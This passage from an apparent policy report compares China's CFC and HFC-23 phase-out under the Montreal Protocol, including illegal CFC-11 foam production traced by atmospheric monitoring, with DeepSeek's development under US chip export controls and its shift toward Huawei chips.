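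Xinhua's *China honors promise to phase out CFC* (2007) puts the capacity covered by the agreement at 122,000 tonnes. That is more than twice China's output in its peak year, so either the plants were running far below capacity or the figure includes lines that had already closed. Spare capacity on anything like that scale would explain why the Fund insisted on dismantling, since an idle plant could have started again as soon as prices rose.

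Sources disagree about how many plants stopped. Xinhua and China Daily say six factories agreed to stop, and the World Bank says China closed its last six. But UN News' *China closes ozone depleting chemical plants as part of UN initiative*, which relies on UNEP, says five of the six remaining plants shut down. Most likely, all six signed and one stayed open to supply makers of medical inhalers, which used CFCs as a propellant. The treaty allows small amounts of production for such essential uses, and China's agreement with the Fund exempted them.

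Chinese inhaler makers still needed CFCs. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, was preparing a separate plan for them, which the Fund approved only in November 2008. On a visit to manufacturers in Wuxi and Shanghai in 2006, officials had found that the companies' figures did not match those in the report meant to verify them, so UNIDO put off submitting the plan for a year to check the numbers again.

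China closed the plants before it had strong penalties for anyone who reopened one. According to TEAP, the timetable for tougher enforcement called for a regulation by December 2008 that would confiscate the proceeds of illegal production and impose fines of several times their value. An updated law was to add prison terms a year later. Until then the government relied mainly on payments, quotas, inspections and direct orders. These measures were enough to shut the factories it knew about, though illegal producers of CFC-11 appeared in the following decade.

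### How substitutes kept the chemical companies in business

For some uses, Chinese industry could replace CFCs with simple chemicals, despite the Ministry of Chemical Industry's early fears about imported substitutes. Dahe.cn (2025), a Chinese news site, reports that refrigerator makers had switched to two simple hydrocarbons, isobutane and cyclopentane, by July 2007. Many had started cutting their CFC use years earlier, because European buyers wanted proof of the cuts and a green label seemed likely to help sales at home. By July 1998, 27 of China's refrigerator makers, out of fewer than 40, had earned the label.

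For other uses, customers switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs). These also damage the ozone layer, but less than CFCs do, and the treaty gave developing countries much longer to give them up. Kelly (2004), in *The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol*, notes that the most common type, HCFC-22, had been produced since the 1950s, so the technology was well known. It is also similar to CFC technology. TEAP judged that a company could adapt an HCFC-22 plant to make CFC-11. This helps explain why chemical companies could change products fairly easily and why dismantling the old plants did not remove the ability to make CFCs.

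China soon became the world's largest producer and user of HCFC-22, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *The HCFC phase-out challenge (3)*. It later made 92 percent of the HCFCs produced in developing countries, according to UN News' *UN to support China in ending production of ozone-depleting substances by 2030*. The Fund agreed to pay China again, starting with $95 million, to begin cutting HCFCs.

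The figures cover the whole industry and do not show what happened to each company that closed a CFC line. But they help explain why $150 million was enough. The Fund paid companies to give up one product while demand for a similar one was growing, which costs much less than paying them to leave the business.

The next group of substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), does not harm the ozone layer. China's state-owned chemical companies invested heavily in HFCs after the country agreed to phase down HCFCs, and earned good profits. Hart (2013), in *China's Shifting Stance on Hydrofluorocarbons*, describes how Sinochem Lantian came to dominate the Chinese market for HFC-134a, a coolant for car air conditioners. The company's net profit from that chemical and other substitutes rose 48 percent between 2010 and 2011.

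HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. From 2009 the United States, Canada and Mexico proposed every year that the ozone treaty limit them too. The Chinese chemical companies, which could not convert their new plants to make anything else, lobbied against the proposal. The environment ministry led China's ozone negotiations but was too weak to overrule the companies. The stronger National Development and Reform Commission, which handled climate policy, had little authority over those negotiations. China's position began to change only in June 2013, when Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed to work together on phasing HFCs down.

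Hart traces the change partly to the commission's growing interest in HFCs and partly to China's export markets. The United States, Japan and Europe were discussing their own limits, which gave Chinese makers of air conditioners a reason to want one international rule. Chinese chemical companies had less reason to hurry, because the main producers of HFC substitutes were DuPont and Honeywell in the United States and Daikin in Japan.

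## Payments and violations in China after the CFC plants closed

After 2010 no country reported making CFCs for ordinary uses. Around 2013, however, large amounts of CFC-11 began entering the atmosphere again, much of it from factories in eastern China that made insulating foam. In the same period a carbon-credit scheme was paying Chinese chemical companies to destroy a waste gas, and some made more of the gas to collect more money.

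### How scientists detected the CFC-11

Scientists can estimate the world's CFC-11 emissions without relying on factory reports. Sunlight in the stratosphere destroys a roughly known share of the gas each year, and stations far from industry measure how fast the amount in the air is falling. To take invented numbers, if sunlight destroys 100,000 tonnes in a year but the total falls by only 50,000, new emissions must have supplied the other 50,000. Scientists expected some emissions from leaking old foam, but they expected those emissions to shrink.

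Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, calculated that emissions had risen by about a quarter, from 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000. At remote stations run by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the concentration of CFC-11 had fallen steadily from 2002 to 2012, but only about half as fast after that. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened by half, which pointed to a source in the north.

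Air samples from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii suggested that the CFC-11 was coming from eastern Asia. Every autumn since 2009, levels of HCFC-22 and dichloromethane, two industrial chemicals that eastern Asia emits in large amounts, had risen and fallen together in the samples. CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. The team traced the most polluted air back along the winds to eastern Asia.

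Old stocks were an unlikely source of the extra CFC-11 emissions. The leak rate from old foam and equipment would have had to double in fifteen years. Emissions from demolished buildings should also have risen first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, yet American emissions were falling. The treaty's technical advisers calculated that 13 million large refrigerators would have to be disposed of every year to produce the extra emissions, according to Feng in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*.

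The size of the increase was less certain than its existence. Stratospheric winds had changed in the same years, and Montzka and colleagues said this might account for up to half of the apparent rise. Later calculations that corrected for the winds still gave an increase of about 13,000 tonnes a year, with a wide margin of error.

The station in Hawaii was too far away for researchers to tell which country was responsible, so Matt Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues used two closer ones, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They used weather data and computer models to simulate how plumes of pollution travel, then compared the results with the CFC-11 measured at the stations, as they explained in an article for Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site. In 2019 they concluded that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014 to 2017 than in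 2008 to 2012, mainly from Shandong, Hebei and the provinces around them.

That was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. Nobody has located the rest, partly because the stations cannot detect emissions from western China or from large parts of Africa, South America and the rest of Asia.

China could not have hidden the extra CFC-11 emissions, because wind carried the gas to instruments in other countries. Researchers could detect it without entering Chinese factories or trusting China's production figures. AI training leaves no such trace in the air, so checking limits on it would require other evidence. Even for CFC-11, about five years passed between the first extra emissions and the published finding, and the method could trace emissions to a province but not to a company.

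### What investigators found in the foam industry

The Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, searched for the companies using CFC-11. It bought chemicals online, had them tested, and talked to traders and executives. EIA's *Blowing It* (2018) reports that eighteen companies in ten provinces used CFC-11 to make foam. Laboratory tests later confirmed the chemical in foam samples from companies EIA had investigated. According to EIA, more than 85 percent of the companies it surveyed admitted using CFC-11.

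EIA estimated that the industry released 10,300 to 12,200 tonnes a year from 2012 to 2017. The estimate is higher than what Rigby's team found, but it covers the whole country and depends on what traders and executives said about their own trade.

Foam makers used CFC-11 illegally mainly because it was cheaper. One company told EIA that HCFC-141b, the usual legal chemical for blowing foam, cost 1,000 yuan (about $150) a tonne more. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang 2024) gives EIA's explanation for the timing. In 2012 China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings, and in 2013 it began cutting the supply of HCFC-141b, as the ozone treaty required. HCFC prices rose, and some foam makers secretly went back to CFC-11. The HCFC cuts had therefore made it more profitable to violate the treaty's earlier phase-out of CFCs. Newer substitutes did not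 help much because they were expensive and foreign companies controlled the supply.

The penalties were too small to change this. Cooling Post's *CFC11 in China a "massive crime"* (2018), which summarises EIA's findings, reports that offenders faced confiscation and a fine of between 5,000 and 1 million yuan. A company that used 500 tonnes of CFC-11 a year would save 500,000 yuan a year, so the smallest fine would equal less than four days' savings and the largest two years'. If inspectors caught it once in ten years and imposed the maximum fine, it would still keep 4 million of the 5 million yuan it had saved, unless they also confiscated a great deal.

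Inspectors seemed unlikely to catch violations often. Company representatives told EIA that the producers were hidden and used "guerilla tactics", moving often to avoid inspections. One said that local officials phoned ahead so that the factory could shut before the city's inspectors arrived. Another factory kept a stock of the legal chemical to show inspectors. Some owners may not have known the rules. Cooling Post, citing the New York Times, quoted a refrigerator maker as saying that "nobody came to check what we were using".

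### China's response

The treaty's members met in Vienna in July 2018, days after EIA published its report. According to Yang, who was in the room, the Chinese delegation reacted angrily. It welcomed the atmospheric research but called EIA's report "baseless accusations" gathered by illegal means. It said officials had followed up on nineteen companies, found no evidence against nine, and still had ten cases open.

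Other governments were worried too. Samoa's delegate said that small island states would have wasted their efforts if large producers did not comply. Japan's delegate suggested that it might be hard to keep paying into the Multilateral Fund at the same level if developing countries were still making CFCs. China was still receiving money from the Fund to close its HCFC lines, so it had funding to lose. But the sums were small for an economy of its size, and its reputation probably mattered more.

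By August the government had found two illegal CFC-11 makers, one in Henan province and one in Liaoning. In a national campaign that autumn, inspectors checked 1,172 companies and found CFC-11 in products from ten. In November the Chinese delegation told the other members that China's system for monitoring ozone-depleting substances was "extremely weak". Inspectors used portable detectors in a second campaign in 2019, and the environment ministry set up a hotline and paid people for reports. It also invited EIA to discuss enforcement.

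NOAA (2021) reports that world emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, about their level before the increase. Eastern China's emissions in 2019 were about 10,000 tonnes a year lower than in 2014 to 2017, a reduction that accounted for between a third and nine-tenths of the world decline. The decline came before the pandemic, so the economic slowdown of 2020 cannot explain it.

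The inspections' contribution to the fall is harder to determine. Emissions of two related chemicals, CFC-12 and carbon tetrachloride, fell in eastern China a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that illegal production was already declining in 2017 and 2018, partly before the national campaign. The refrigerator maker in the New York Times said officials had told the company about CFC-11 only the year before, which would fit an earlier, quieter effort by local governments.

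The inspectors also found far less illegal production than atmospheric measurements suggested. Foam retains much of the CFC-11 used to make it, so production must have exceeded emissions. The treaty's experts estimated illegal production at 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year, according to Cooling Post. China's total legal output of CFCs had peaked at about 55,000 tonnes. The two campaigns found only three production sites, and the first two together accounted for 29.9 tonnes.

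Yang infers from the small number and size of these sites that CFC production had not returned widely. That seems too generous, even if some of the production was outside China. Producers who moved often and got warnings of inspections could have closed or left before inspectors arrived. If so, the campaigns may have worked mainly by scaring them. Foam from those years could hold up to 112,000 tonnes of extra CFC-11 in eastern China alone, which will continue to leak.

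### Why the workshops escaped

China's rules worked best on the companies that made ozone-depleting substances legally. The environment ministry divides each chemical's national quota among about 50 companies, which need a licence and receive frequent inspections. These companies have fixed plants and a lot to lose. The illegal producers had never applied for a licence, so they had no quota and inspectors had no address for them.

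Their customers were also hard to monitor. Many small and medium-sized businesses make foam, and the Fund's early grants had often missed businesses of this kind in the 1990s. Most buy the blowing chemical already mixed into a liquid called white agent, which they combine with a second liquid to make foam. Inspectors have to test white agent to know what is in it, and before 2018 they had neither the equipment nor a procedure, because nobody expected CFC-11 to come back. Traders also told EIA that CFC-11 was easy to export in white agent.

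The law punished production without a quota licence. No such licence existed for chemicals that China had already phased out, so there was some doubt about whether the law covered them. In September 2019 the ministry issued a legal opinion that it did.

China's licensing of AI services might have a similar blind spot, since it also depends on companies coming forward before they launch.

Regulators could have monitored carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11, which is itself an ozone-depleting substance. The treaty bans most direct uses of it but leaves its use as a feedstock (an ingredient for making other chemicals) uncontrolled. According to *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (2020), negotiators assumed that factories would contain or destroy feedstock gases, but they were wrong about carbon tetrachloride. *Continued Emissions of the Ozone-Depleting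 Substance Carbon Tetrachloride From Eastern Asia* (Lunt et al., 2018) found that emissions from eastern China did not fall between 2009 and 2016, and that a new source seemed to have appeared in Shandong after 2012. Shandong was also one of the main sources of the new CFC-11.

Hu Jianxin, a professor at Peking University, advised the government in 2018 to concentrate on carbon tetrachloride, and China began its new monitoring network with that chemical. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* (2024) reports continuing emissions of the chemical, this time from measurements inside China, at two sites in Zhejiang province.

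The government has since tightened the rules at each point where the old system failed. It issued inspection guidelines and a standard test for ozone-depleting substances in industrial products, and in 2024 it substantially raised penalties. A plan for 2025 to 2030 also requires sellers to register and online platforms to block unauthorised sales, according to Climate Cooperation China's *China releases 2025–2030 national plan for the implementation of the Montreal Protocol*.

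The same plan bans HCFC-141b in foam from 2026. The ban will test these rules because it removes the main legal alternative to CFC-11. Foam makers appear to have kept relying on HCFC-141b after the crackdown. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* (2022) estimates that eastern China emitted 6,800 tonnes of it in 2020, up from 3,700 in 2008, although both figures have wide margins of error.

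### Carbon credits for HFC-23

Foam makers broke the rules to save money. A bad rule also let companies profit legally from HFC-23, a waste gas that forms when factories make the coolant HCFC-22. A tonne of HFC-23 warms the climate as much as 14,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and factories can burn it cheaply.

From 2006 a United Nations programme, the Clean Development Mechanism, gave HCFC-22 producers in China and other developing countries carbon credits for destroying HFC-23. The producers sold the credits to rich countries, which used them to meet their climate targets. Each credit stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide, and destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits, based on an older, lower estimate of how much the gas warms the climate.

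Inside Climate News' *China Just Entered a Major International Climate Agreement* (2021) gives a later estimate, based on plants in eastern China that already had incinerators. Destroying 15,900 tonnes of HFC-23 would cost about $46 million, or $2,900 a tonne. At 11,700 credits a tonne, a plant with these costs would break even by selling its credits for about 25 cents each.

The table shows what happens at a higher price. The $10 price and the amounts of waste are invented, and the rest follows from the figures above.

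| For every 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 | Careful plant | Wasteful plant |
|---|---|---|
| HFC-23 produced | 2 tonnes | 3 tonnes |
| Credits earned | 23,400 | 35,100 |
| Income from credits at $10 | $234,000 | $351,000 |
| Cost of destruction | $5,800 | $8,700 |
| Profit from destruction | $228,200 | $342,300 |

The careful plant earns $2,282 from credits on every tonne of HCFC-22, in addition to what customers pay for the coolant, so it can profit even if it sells the HCFC-22 at a loss. It can earn even more by running its equipment badly, because each extra tonne of waste brings in another $114,100.

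Producers responded by making more HCFC-22 than the market needed and by making it inefficiently. Avipsa Mahapatra of EIA says that they earned billions of dollars and that producing HFC-23 in order to destroy it became their main business.

The programme paid for each tonne destroyed but did too little to limit how much a company produced. China's plan for closing its CFC plants avoided this problem by paying for permanent closures, so a company could not earn more by making more CFCs.

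The European Union, the biggest buyer, stopped accepting the credits in 2013, and their price collapsed. Burning HFC-23 now cost plants money and earned them nothing, so many may have released it instead. World emissions of HFC-23 soon rose above their level before the programme began.

### The 2013 agreement to end HCFC production

The Fund made a better deal with China over HCFCs that same year. According to UNEP's *UN to Support China to Phase out Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2013), China would receive up to $380 million to end HCFC production by 2030 for the uses the treaty controls. This was potentially the Fund's largest project, and the maximum payment was more than twice what the Fund had paid to close the CFC plants.

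China agreed to close and dismantle its production lines, including idle capacity. The Fund would verify each stage before paying for the next, and would deduct any interest China earned on the money.

As another condition, China promised that no plant paid to stop making HCFC-22 as a coolant would switch to making it as feedstock, the raw material for Teflon and other products. The treaty does not limit HCFC-22 production for this use, so without the promise a company could have taken the money and kept the same line running to supply a Teflon maker.

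The promise did not cover new plants that received no money. Inside Climate News reported that by 2021 ten companies had built or were building HCFC-22 capacity begun after April 2015, and that three others were expanding. It calculated that these projects could together produce about 9,200 tonnes of HFC-23 a year, more than half of what the world was then releasing. The 2013 agreement committed China only to "make best efforts" on HFC-23.

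From 2015 China again paid for the destruction of HFC-23. It offered existing plants a smaller subsidy than the credits had provided, and excluded new capacity so that nobody would build a plant to collect the money. Eleven producers took part and, according to reports that the World Bank verified, eliminated 98 percent of their HFC-23 emissions. New plants had to destroy the gas at their own expense, but this rule was only a ministry circular, and Hu said it came without "any real verification".

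The subsidy ended in 2019, and Hu called 2020 "a year without regulation". Most producers told his team that they had kept destroying HFC-23 anyway, but one said it had stopped, and two had no incinerator. In September 2021 China came under the Kigali Amendment, the 2016 agreement that added HFCs to the ozone treaty, and ordered every HCFC-22 producer to destroy HFC-23. IGSD (2024), a policy brief from an environmental group in Washington, describes this as part of a gradual move from voluntary incentives to compulsory rules.

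As with CFC-11, the official figures did not match atmospheric measurements. Chinese plants reportedly kept 99.8 percent of their HFC-23 out of the atmosphere in 2018, but measured world emissions of the gas reached a record that year. The treaty's scientific panel later estimated that unreported Chinese emissions made up 18 to 55 percent of the gap between reported and measured emissions from 2015 to 2022. The *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel* (2025) puts the worldwide gap for 2023 at 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, about the same as the year before. China's current plan includes automatic monitoring of HFC-23 at the source.

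## DeepSeek's growth under chip export controls

The Multilateral Fund paid Chinese chemical companies to stop making CFCs. DeepSeek, probably the Chinese AI developer best known abroad, grew on private money while the United States was trying to limit its supply of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls the chip shortage the company's main problem, which suggests that foreigners could offer it access to chips. But DeepSeek has learned to do more with each chip, and it now uses Chinese chips to serve many of its customers.

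### From hedge fund to AI developer

Liang ran a hedge fund called High-Flyer before starting DeepSeek in 2023, as Ma recounts in *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek* (2025). The fund had bought a large stock of Nvidia's A100 chips before American export controls stopped such sales to China in October 2022. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) puts the fund's cluster at 10,000 chips, the first of that size in Asia, and suggests that this early access may partly explain DeepSeek's later efficiency. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods.

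Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the model sold elsewhere, which kept it within the 2022 rules, but Washington banned it too a year later. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and that the company has faced several investigations into whether it obtained restricted chips through Singapore.

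R1 followed in January 2025. DeepSeek built it from V3 and trained it to work through a problem in writing before answering. The two models performed nearly as well as the best American ones at a much lower reported cost. On 27 January, the Nasdaq index of American shares fell by more than 3 percent, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington.

DeepSeek has since replaced both models. It released V4 in 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, followed in September by V4.1-Flash, which also took over V4-Pro's customers.

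| Model | Total parameters | Parameters used per token | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion tokens |
| V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion tokens |
| V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8 billion reading, 16 billion writing | 45 trillion tokens |

A token is a word or part of a word.

DeepSeek took no outside investment until mid-2026, when it raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Jiemian News's *DeepSeek融资会议实录* (2026) reports that Liang put in about 20 billion, the internet company Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL's group 5 billion. Liang told investors that the government would not give the company any money. But ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) lists the Chinese government among the outside investors. Jiemian's figures for named investors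 add up to 50 billion yuan without a state fund, so any government money probably came through one of them. Any such money would have bought shares rather than been a grant, and Liang kept full voting control.

### What V3 cost

DeepSeek's best-known figure is the $5.6 million it reported as the cost of training V3. The company calculated this in the model's technical report by multiplying the total hours its chips ran by an assumed rental price of $2 per chip per hour.

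| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final training on instructions and reasoning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

With 2,048 chips running together, that comes to about 57 days.

The sum is a reasonable estimate of what one successful run used up. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and trial experiments. It also leaves out salaries and the price of the chips. If each H800 cost $30,000 (an illustrative figure), the cluster would have cost $61 million, eleven times the published total. A rival starting from nothing would have had to pay for the chips, salaries, research and experiments as well.

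American security agencies made a different objection in September 2026, according to *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026). They alleged that DeepSeek could understate the cost because it had trained on the outputs of American models. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "groundless". Even if the agencies are right, the arithmetic for the final run could still be correct, but it would leave out the cost of the American companies' work in producing the answers that DeepSeek learned from.

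### How DeepSeek saves on chips

An ordinary language model uses every parameter to process every token. DeepSeek uses a mixture-of-experts design, which divides most of the parameters into small groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that V4-Pro uses only about 3 percent of its parameters for each token.

A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V4-Pro, that gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations. If all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active for every token, the total would have been about 33 times as high. By the same rule, V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so V4-Pro needed roughly three times as much computing. DeepSeek has used the computing it saved to train larger models on more text, and it wants more chips than before.

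The design's drawback is that the experts are on different chips, so tokens have to travel between them. This was awkward on the H800 because Nvidia had slowed its data transfer. For V4, DeepSeek split the experts into batches, so that the chips calculate for one batch while data for the next is in transit. DeepSeek calculated that a connection carrying one gigabyte per second can then keep up with 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip doing 1,000 trillion operations per second would need about 163 gigabytes per second, and a faster connection would add little. DeepSeek tested the method on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and measured speeds 1.5 to 1.73 times those of versions without the overlap.

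The second saving is in memory. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to relate each token to the ones before it. To avoid repeating work, it keeps a record of every earlier token in a cache, which takes up a lot of expensive memory when the text is long. V4 compresses this cache in two ways, using one in some layers of the network and the other in the rest:

- In some layers, it merges neighbouring tokens into one entry and then consults only the entries most relevant to the current token.
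- In others, it merges much longer runs of tokens and consults all the entries.

It also keeps the most recent tokens uncompressed, since they tend to matter most. With a million tokens in context, V4-Pro needs 10 percent as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and 27 percent as much computation per token.

V4.1-Flash goes further, with a cache that takes 890 bytes per token, about 437 times less than that of DeepSeek's first model in 2023, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. A conversation of a million tokens therefore needs 0.89 gigabytes. At the old rate it would have needed about 389, enough to fill nearly three of Huawei's current AI chips, which have up to about 137 gigabytes of memory in the version described below. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also describes a network with 20 layers for reading and 20 for writing, which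 is probably why reading uses half as many parameters as writing. This suits AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and spend much of their time reading.

DeepSeek's third method is to use less precise numbers. Developers commonly train models with 16-bit numbers, but DeepSeek did much of V3's training in 8 bits, which halves the memory and data traffic for those numbers. V4 stores its experts in 4 bits. Storing all of V4-Pro's parameters in 4 bits instead of 16 would shrink them from 3.2 terabytes to 0.8. The 4-bit format causes rounding errors, so DeepSeek trained the model to work with it. The format does not yet speed up the calculations, but DeepSeek expects that future chips could make them about a third more efficient.

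Brendan Burke, a chip analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed, says Chinese labs found forms of attention that need less compute because they had less of it, while American labs at first just used more chips. That is plausible for the work on slow connections, a limit the export rules created. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because any company that charges by the token gains from a smaller cache, and mixture-of-experts models existed before the controls.

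### The founder's complaint about chips

Liang was complaining about chips before most people outside China had heard of him. "Money has never been the problem for us," he said in an interview quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, blaming the bans on advanced chips instead. In the same period, he said in an interview cited by CyberScoop that many Chinese chip projects could not develop because no community of engineers had formed around them.

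Liang was more specific with investors in 2026, according to leaked minutes that neither he nor DeepSeek has confirmed. He believed that larger models would keep getting better and said that only a lack of compute stopped DeepSeek from building them. In his view, scaling had reached its limit for Silicon Valley, but Chinese companies were nowhere near that point. He also blamed a lack of chips for the shortage of experienced researchers, because people with less compute run fewer experiments and learn less. Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* quotes him as tracing "all the differences" to computing power. Li's (2026) *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* reports that he put China's lag at six to 18 months.

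Liang had a reason to say that chips were holding DeepSeek back, since he was raising money at the time, some of it presumably for chips. But he had said much the same when he was not looking for investors, and DeepSeek's prices also suggest a shortage. When it launched V4, it charged up to 12 times more for Pro than for Flash and blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. If DeepSeek had chips to spare, it would have had little reason to discourage customers from using its best model.

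The shortage has causes besides export controls. Liang also said that China spreads its resources over too many developers, while the United States concentrates its own in about three, and that he expected the number of Chinese developers to fall to three or four. Chinese companies also invest less in AI than American ones, so some of the gap would remain even if Nvidia could sell freely to China.

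### Running and training models on Huawei chips

Running a model (inference) is easier to move to new chips than training one. A company can divide customers' requests among many small groups of chips, and if one group fails, the others keep working. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly for weeks, so a slow connection or a software fault can delay all of them.

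DeepSeek has made the most progress in running its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 DeepSeek announced it had worked with Huawei on open programming tools for the chips. On 1 December it published the software it uses to run V4.1-Flash on them, and said the system was already handling substantial live traffic on the Ascend 950. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) gives figures from a two-hour period. The average request contained about 98,000 tokens, the typical wait for the first word was 277 milliseconds, and each answer then arrived at about 138 tokens per second.

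Those speeds are good for an ordinary user, although caching helped, since the system had already processed most of the text in each request. The company also reported revenue of 118 yuan (about $17) per chip per hour at off-peak prices, according to TMTPost's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码*. The company did not say what share of its traffic runs on Huawei chips, and the same software supports Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

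There is less evidence about which chips DeepSeek used for training. Huawei says its chips were used for part of the training of V4-Flash, and DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware says DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei's Ascend chips, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the controls. The South China Morning Post wrote after V4's release that leading Chinese models still depended on American chips for training. Huawei's narrower claim seems the safest to rely on, and even if it is true, DeepSeek could have done most of the training on Nvidia chips.

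Models can be trained on Ascend chips, as Meituan did with LongCat 2.0. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes an intermediate step, adjusting all the parameters of V4 models on an Ascend cluster after their main training. Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

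Even chips that only run models can help with training. CFi.CN's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) summarises Chinese brokers, who point out that moving customers to Huawei's Ascend chips frees Nvidia chips. For example, a company that has 10,000 Nvidia chips and needs 6,000 of them to serve customers can train with only 4,000. If Huawei chips take over serving customers, the company can train with all 10,000 without importing any more.

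Huawei needs DeepSeek too. Shan and Patel (2026) observe in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that Huawei has no leading AI lab of its own to prove what its chips can do, while DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". They expect DeepSeek to be using mainly Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027. They also found signs of manufacturing problems. Only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory meet the intended standard, so it sells the Ascend 950 in many weaker variants. The variant they tested had the 137 gigabytes of memory mentioned above.

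### Whether the export controls worked

Brookings saw DeepSeek's early models as a sign that export controls have limits. On this view, the United States withheld its best chips, and a Chinese company responded by finding ways to need fewer of them. Critics of the controls have since cited Huawei's progress as further evidence. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, reports their argument that workarounds become permanent, while a later American government can revise the controls.

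Supporters of the controls reply that DeepSeek would be further ahead with more chips. RAND drew this conclusion from Liang's own complaints and called for stronger controls. The Foundation for American Innovation argued in early 2025 that the controls had not yet had time to take effect, because each generation of chips takes two or three years to reach users and DeepSeek was still using older stock.

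V3 and R1 are weak evidence for either side of the debate over export controls, because they reveal little about what a Chinese lab can do when it cannot buy good chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls, after years of practice on chips bought before the controls existed. V4 is a better test, and on the whole it favours supporters of the controls, because DeepSeek built a strong model but could not supply enough of it to meet demand.

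Efficiency also does less to help a company catch up than the critics suggest. DeepSeek publishes its methods, so American companies can use them on many more chips. To gain on those companies, DeepSeek would have to keep finding improvements faster than they can copy them.

The critics have a stronger point about Huawei. Without controls, DeepSeek would have had little reason to rewrite its software for a weaker chip, and Huawei would have had a harder time finding a demanding customer. DeepSeek has now published that software, which spares other Chinese developers some of that work. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Fortune (2025) that the United States had already "paid the price" by alerting China to the importance of chips, and concluded that it should at least make the controls work. Her argument is a reasonable one for enforcing the existing controls, but it does not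 show that adopting them was a good idea.

Both sides may be right about different periods. The controls seem to have slowed DeepSeek from about 2024, but also to have sped up the development of a Chinese alternative that will make the controls less effective later. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* similarly argues that controls can at best slow and disrupt China's efforts. Asia Society mentions projections in the U.S. Congress that China will make chips equivalent to Nvidia's H200 in 2028. If that is roughly right, access to American chips will be of much use to DeepSeek for only a limited time.

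### DeepSeek and a CFC plant

China also risked losing its foreign supplies of CFCs under the ozone treaty's trade ban, but it joined the treaty before the cut-off and kept its suppliers. When DeepSeek lost access to the best chips, China had no treaty it could sign to regain that access, so DeepSeek and Huawei set about replacing the chips. DeepSeek's history gives some idea of what China's chemical industry might have done if China had stayed out of the ozone treaty, although CFCs were far easier to make than advanced chips.

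No international fund paid for DeepSeek's growth, so none can threaten to withhold the next instalment. Buying out DeepSeek would also cost much more. The Multilateral Fund paid $150 million to close all of China's CFC production, and DeepSeek raised nearly fifty times as much in a single round. Liang also seems unlikely to sell. He told investors that the company's aim was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever people can, and serving customers was a by-product. CFC manufacturers mainly wanted to stay in business and could switch to similar chemicals.

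It is also unclear what a buyer would pay DeepSeek to close. Inspectors could check that a CFC production line had closed permanently, but DeepSeek uses its chips for experiments and serving customers as well as training new models, so shutting them down would end much more than frontier development. Liang thinks the team is what matters, and told investors that he could carry on after any setback as long as it stayed together. Even if the team broke up, other companies would still have DeepSeek's published methods and open weights.

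## Alibaba's Qwen team, an AI lab inside a global company

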